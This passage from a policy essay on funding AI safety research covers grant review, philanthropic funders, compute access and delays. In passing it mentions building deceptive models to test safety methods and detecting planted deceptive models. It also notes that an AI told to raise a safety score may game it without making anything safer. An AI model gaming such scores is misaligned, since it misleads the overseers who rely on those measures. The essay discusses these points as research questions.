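Companies may still spend too little on this kind of work. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, this hurts the agency's reputation but not the supplier's. The supplier can charge more for a safer model, but the agencies bargain over the price and keep part of the gain, so the supplier may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors, not catastrophes. A grant to a university would be an awkward remedy, because the supplier already has the staff and the language model. A minimum safety standard raises investment in Tsoy's model, though a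 strict one also cuts profits and might drive the supplier out of the market.

Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. Public money is better spent on designing them, and on checking that they catch real faults, than on running them for companies. A developer that has to run evaluations to satisfy a regulator or an insurer will pay to do so. But the inventor of a good test earns little, because every developer can use it once it is published. Developers also have a reason to prefer tests that their models pass.

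That leaves research that no developer has much reason to buy, such as theory about why training gives a model one goal and not another, independent criticism of companies' methods, and studies of harm to people who are not customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-generated intimate images, where the victims suffer harm that the developer does not. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies Nelson and Arrow's reasoning about spillovers to exploratory safety research, which has mostly upfront costs. It concludes that firms probably do too little of this research and that public grants "remain essential". Compulsory insurance might also help. If the developers jointly owned the insurer, they would in effect share the cost of research that helps them all.

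Delaney and colleagues tried to predict which topics companies would neglect, by asking whether each one would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Three topics did badly:

- building AI systems that are safe by design, for example with formal proofs
- making simple models that deceive people, so that researchers can test safety methods on them
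- preventing harm from the way AI systems interact with one another

Only three of the 80 papers covered any of these topics. The count ends in mid-2024 and leaves out unpublished work, so companies may do more of this research than the count shows. But the Alignment Project later funded an example of the first topic, LawZero's Scientist AI.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of safety research lacks a commercial return, and such research is hard to distinguish from the rest. UK AISI evidently expected some of the Alignment Project's work to make money, since it offered winners venture capital investment as well as grants. To identify research without a commercial return, a programme could ask applicants who else would pay for their project and have someone who knows the companies check the answer.

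Moving research to universities does not necessarily fill the gaps that companies leave. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. They searched for high-stakes subjects that arise once people are using a model, such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities' dealt with these subjects, even though the universities had no products to protect. Strauss and colleagues think one reason is that companies hold the data on how people use their models.

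### Who is left to review?

A review panel needs people who understand the work and have no stake in the decision, but in AI safety these requirements conflict. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities they studied. Many of the best-qualified reviewers therefore work for companies whose methods a proposal might criticise. Others get their funding from the same few philanthropies. Companies could influence the Alignment Project more directly, because UK AISI allowed funders including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business to score applications.

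Good researchers also have little time to review. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, so every day that a good researcher spends reviewing takes valuable time away from research. Four reviews of each of the Alignment Project's 800 short applications would have meant 3,200 reviews, or more than 100 per specialist if only 30 had been available.

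However, much of the judging does not require alignment specialists. An economist can assess a project on the theory of incentives, and a mathematician can say whether a plan for a proof looks promising. An alignment researcher would then only have to judge whether the result would matter for alignment. UK AISI found more than 150 outside reviewers for its systemic safety grants, and 150 people could have done the same 3,200 reviews at about 21 each.

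Ties to companies are easier to manage if the people who have them advise without voting. A company engineer may be the only person who knows that a proposed method would fail on a large model. A panel should hear that, but it can do so without letting the engineer's employer score the proposal. An agency could publish reviewers' affiliations after each round, even if it kept secret who had reviewed what. The rules would also have to cover officials, because an official who might soon want a job or a grant has a conflict of interest too. Several members of UK AISI's alignment team left in 2026 to start an organisation that a philanthropy funds, though there is no sign that this affected any award.

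The shortage of independent reviewers is a reason to design panels carefully rather than abandon them, because philanthropies draw on the same small group of experts.

### What counts as good work?

Researchers do not agree on what counts as AI safety. Delaney and colleagues counted only techniques for building safer systems, while Strauss and colleagues also counted work on bias and on models already in use. Even people who agree on a definition may disagree about which research is worth doing. A review panel whose members disagree in these ways could easily favour what it recognises, such as a well-known method or a famous university.

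Grant recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund suggest that the AI safety field has no settled idea of merit. The fund, which recommends grants to the donor Jaan Tallinn, had three groups of evaluators in 2025, and any group could support any eligible application. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows that one group recommended $12,000 for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems and $1,530,000 for the AI Futures Project, while another recommended $1,002,000 and $361,000 respectively. These gaps exaggerate the disagreement, because the groups had different aims and one may have given less because another was already giving enough, but those reasons are unlikely to explain such large differences.

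Reviewers of chemistry and medicine also agree poorly about which proposals to fund, so low agreement would count against nearly all grant review, as well as AI safety. Some questions in AI safety can be settled, such as whether a proof is valid, or whether a method for detecting deception finds the deceptive models that another team has planted among honest ones. Panels could ask applicants to name a test like this in advance. Panels could then give more weight to whether the test is fair than to whether they like the approach.

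Nobody can yet test whether a result about today's models will hold for much more capable ones, and reasonable experts will go on disagreeing about it. A funder can respond by backing rival approaches, or by drawing lots among proposals that pass a basic review. The Alignment Project required an application to pass all five criteria, which works against unusual ideas because a single doubt about feasibility could rule one out. Its winners still came from fields as different as economics and cognitive science, so the assessors were at least willing to fund people from outside AI safety.

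### Seven months in a fast-moving field

The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025. UK AISI planned to tell applicants the results between 5 and 19 November. The public announcement came on 20 February 2026, at the close of an AI summit in India, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That was nearly seven months after the project opened.

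A common measure of AI progress is the length of the longest task that a system can complete about half the time, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. Several estimates from 2026, including one by Anthropic, put the doubling time of this length at about four months. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of a little over three in the 6.7 months between the competition's opening and the government's announcement of the winners. If the best system could do a two-hour task at the opening, the best system at the announcement could do one of more than six hours. By the end of a six-month project that began on the day of the announcement, the length would be about nine times what it was when the competition opened.

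The threefold figure is probably unfair to UK AISI, because the government may have held the announcement for the summit and the winners may have known for weeks. If they heard by 19 November, as planned, the task length would have grown by a factor of 1.9. Research also does not become obsolete in proportion to task length, but the models in a proposal may no longer be the ones that matter when the money arrives.

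How much the delay in awarding peer-reviewed grants matters depends on the research. If a team measures how often a particular chatbot lies under pressure, the developer may replace that chatbot before the paper comes out. A proof that a certain training procedure cannot reward a certain kind of lie covers every model trained that way, however capable, as long as its assumptions hold. Theory can still become outdated if developers adopt a new procedure that breaks those assumptions, and experiments can produce lasting tools, such as a test that other people can run on next year's models. A slow funder should therefore favour theory and reusable tools, and leave quick measurements of current models to organisations that can start at once.

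Public grants can take less than seven months. For its smaller Challenge Fund, the UK AI Security Institute aimed to shortlist applications in two to four weeks, develop them in about two more, and decide in another four. The task length would grow by 40 to 50 per cent in those eight to ten weeks. The institute may not have met these targets. Longer awards would also help, because a team with a three-year grant and the freedom to change direction can drop an experiment once it becomes outdated.

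### Computing power and access to models

An average Alignment Project grant, about £450,000, would pay for only a small fraction of the computing that AI companies use to train their best models. Even Resolution, with up to $160 million, plans no large training runs. If dangerous behaviour appears only in the largest models, grant-funded researchers may be studying models that don't show it.

Some companies have offered researchers computing power. The Alignment Project's winners could get computing time from Amazon. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's platform, which lets researchers retrain open-weight models, whose internal settings anyone can download. Nvidia has promised British researchers $50 million of computing a year for five years, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million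 in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*. That would far exceed the cash in the British grant programmes. These gifts also shape the research, because credits for one company's platform go to projects that suit it, and researchers who depend on a company's computers may hesitate to criticise it.

But a lot of safety research needs little computing, and theory often needs almost none. Delaney and colleagues suggest that universities are well suited to interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, because researchers can improve its techniques without the largest models. Open-weight models are also good enough for some important experiments, such as testing whether a model's safeguards survive retraining meant to remove them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which extra computing for safety helps relatively little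 when much of the progress comes without it. Slowing down AI development then helps more, because it allows more time for the work that doesn't depend on extra computing.

Access is the harder problem, because no grant can buy material that companies will not sell. Strauss and colleagues give as examples records of how users interact with models, reports of safety incidents, and the data that companies use to shape a model's behaviour. When companies share such material with universities, they typically require researchers to get company approval before publishing.

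A government, unlike a charity, can require access by law or negotiate for it when buying AI services. UK AISI says that its own staff have priority access to the top models. If it could extend some of that access to its grantees, under security rules but with no company veto over publication, this might help them more than a larger grant. Strauss and colleagues also want legal protection for companies that share data, since the records could otherwise be used against them in court. A grant of money alone is a poor fit for research on the newest models, but an agency can offer other things with it, such as access.

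### Research that also speeds up AI

RLHF made chatbots both safer and much better products, which helped bring more money into AI. Delaney and colleagues write that there is "no clear boundary" between safety research and capabilities research. A reviewer who scored an early RLHF proposal on originality and likely usefulness would have rated it highly on both, without having to consider whether it would also speed up AI development.

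The Alignment Project's five criteria do not include that question either, and one of the projects it funds shows why the question is difficult. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli's project at Stanford aims to make training more predictable, so that developers can steer models towards safer behaviour. UK AISI says the team will also test whether changing one part of a language model can make training faster and improve performance. If it can, every developer could use the change, including those with no interest in the safety work. But companies are unlikely to adopt a safer training method that is slower than their current one, so the safety benefit may depend on the speed.

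An agency could ask reviewers to compare how much a project would help safety with how much it would help capabilities. NSF's call made a start by excluding projects that would improve safety only by making a system more accurate. For some projects, researchers could measure both effects directly. Thinking Machines Lab suggests training a model in defensive cybersecurity skills and then measuring how much the training helps defenders compared with attackers. Reviewers cannot know the result in advance, but they could make the measurement a condition of the grant.

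Work that would speed up AI usually has commercial value, so a company will probably pay for it sooner or later. A public funder that leaves such work to companies saves money and avoids adding to the acceleration. Commercial value is an imperfect guide to what will speed up AI, since pure theory could turn out to have uses that nobody foresaw. Keeping a worrying result secret would limit the harm but also the spillovers that justified the grant, so an agency should do it rarely.

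### How philanthropic funders choose

Coefficient Giving relies mainly on the judgement of its staff. An employee investigates a possible grant, and usually only one other person has to approve it. Coefficient Giving says it took 12 days from its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million to help him set up an institute. It committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than five times the combined total for NSF's programme and the two British ones. It says staff time is now the main limit on its work.

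The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more elaborate method called the S-Process. Each evaluator, or "recommender", draws a curve for every application to show how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the applicant already has. Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to divide between organisations A and B. She values the first dollar to A at 10 points and the first dollar to B at 6, and each value falls by 2 points with every $100,000 the organisation receives. She should give A the first $200,000, which lowers the value of its next dollar to 6, and then split the remaining $100,000 equally, so that A gets $250,000 and B gets $50,000. Under a payline, B might have received everything it asked for or nothing.

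Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how much he values letting each one direct more of his money. Software combines all the curves, the recommenders discuss and revise them, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts. One enthusiastic recommender can therefore get an organisation funded, somewhat like a reviewer with a golden ticket. The fund also adds a simulated recommender whose curves are the average of everyone's, which gives some weight to broad support.

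A Survival and Flourishing Fund round lasts six to eight months, according to the fund, about as long as the Alignment Project's. To shorten the wait, people the fund calls speculators can approve smaller grants before the round ends, and most organisations get that money within a month of approval. These early grants made up almost $7 million of the 2025 round's roughly $35 million. The speculators also largely determine which applications reach the recommenders, since more than 95 per cent of those evaluated in past rounds had first won one of these grants.

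Speculators practise a form of regranting, in which a funder lets trusted people give away part of its money. Resolution will also regrant, because its grant from Coefficient includes a small budget for alignment research elsewhere and for shared services the field relies on. Regranting can reach people a large funder has never heard of. But the money tends to go to people the regranter already knows, and an organisation that makes grants in its own field may be funding its partners or rivals.

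Public agencies could copy the early grants. If UK AISI had given each of its 101 shortlisted applicants £20,000 in September 2025, it would have spent about £2 million, or 7.5 per cent of the £27 million fund. The applicants could have started work months before the announcement, and the panel would have had early results as well as plans to assess. About 40 of the grants, worth some £800,000, would have gone to projects that the panel later rejected.

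Political appointees cannot cancel a philanthropy's grants when the government changes, but each philanthropy depends on very few donors. Tallinn funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round and sets its priorities, and Coefficient will at first be Resolution's only funder. A researcher who disagrees with Coefficient's staff about where the danger lies has few other large philanthropies to try. Public grants are valuable partly because they give such researchers a second chance with different judges, even if those judges are no better.

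Philanthropies also owe the public less explanation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is unusually open about its results, publishing most awards with the amount each group recommended. But three of its 12 recommenders in 2025 were anonymous, and speculators may be too. Coefficient's quick approvals rely on two people's judgement. That may be a reasonable way to spend a donor's money, but taxpayers can expect more, including individual feedback, which the Alignment Project did not give to applicants it rejected at the first stage.

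### When AI systems do some of the research

Resolution claims that the best AI systems can now make real progress on alignment theory, and it is building its research around them. Its researchers would set problems and check the results, while AI systems would do much of the reasoning. If this approach works, it would change what grants should fund.

There is little evidence so far. Resolution is trying to attract staff and more donors, and its announcement gives no examples of results. Coefficient's decision to guarantee it $108 million suggests that well-informed outsiders find the plan plausible, though funders expect many of their bets to fail. Resolution gives a good reason to start with theory, which is that researchers have better ways to check it. A person or a program can verify a proof no matter who wrote it. In experiments, an AI system told to raise a safety score may find a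 way to do so without making anything safer. But checking a proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the definitions. Someone still has to decide whether a mathematical definition of honesty captures what people mean by it, and proofs based on a flawed definition could be valid but useless.

Most grant budgets go largely to salaries. A project that relies on AI systems also has to buy tokens, the units of text that companies charge for when a model is used, and pay for checking. Suppose a system produces 200 attempted proofs a month, four of them are worth having, and a researcher needs a day to check each attempt. Finding the four takes 200 days of checking, or 50 days each. If an automatic checker throws out 90 per cent of the bad attempts, the researcher has about 24 left to read, which is six days for each good one. In this example the checker would help the project far more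 than additional attempts would, and a grant that paid only for tokens would waste most of them.

The prices and capabilities of AI systems also change quickly. An applicant who has to fix the split between salaries and computing seven months in advance will probably get it wrong, so funders should let grantees move money between the two. Funders should also expect some of the money to go to AI companies, which sell access to the systems that do the work. A grantee whose job is to criticise a company's model should not depend on that company's goodwill to run it. Open-weight models may be a useful fallback.

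If AI systems will soon do this work more cheaply, a funder could reasonably delay routine proofs and standard experiments, which may cost much less in a year. Waiting makes less sense for hiring people and choosing problems. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to recruit and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. A public programme could spend most of its first payments on people, definitions and ways of checking results, and hold back part of the computing budget until the team knows what it wants to run.
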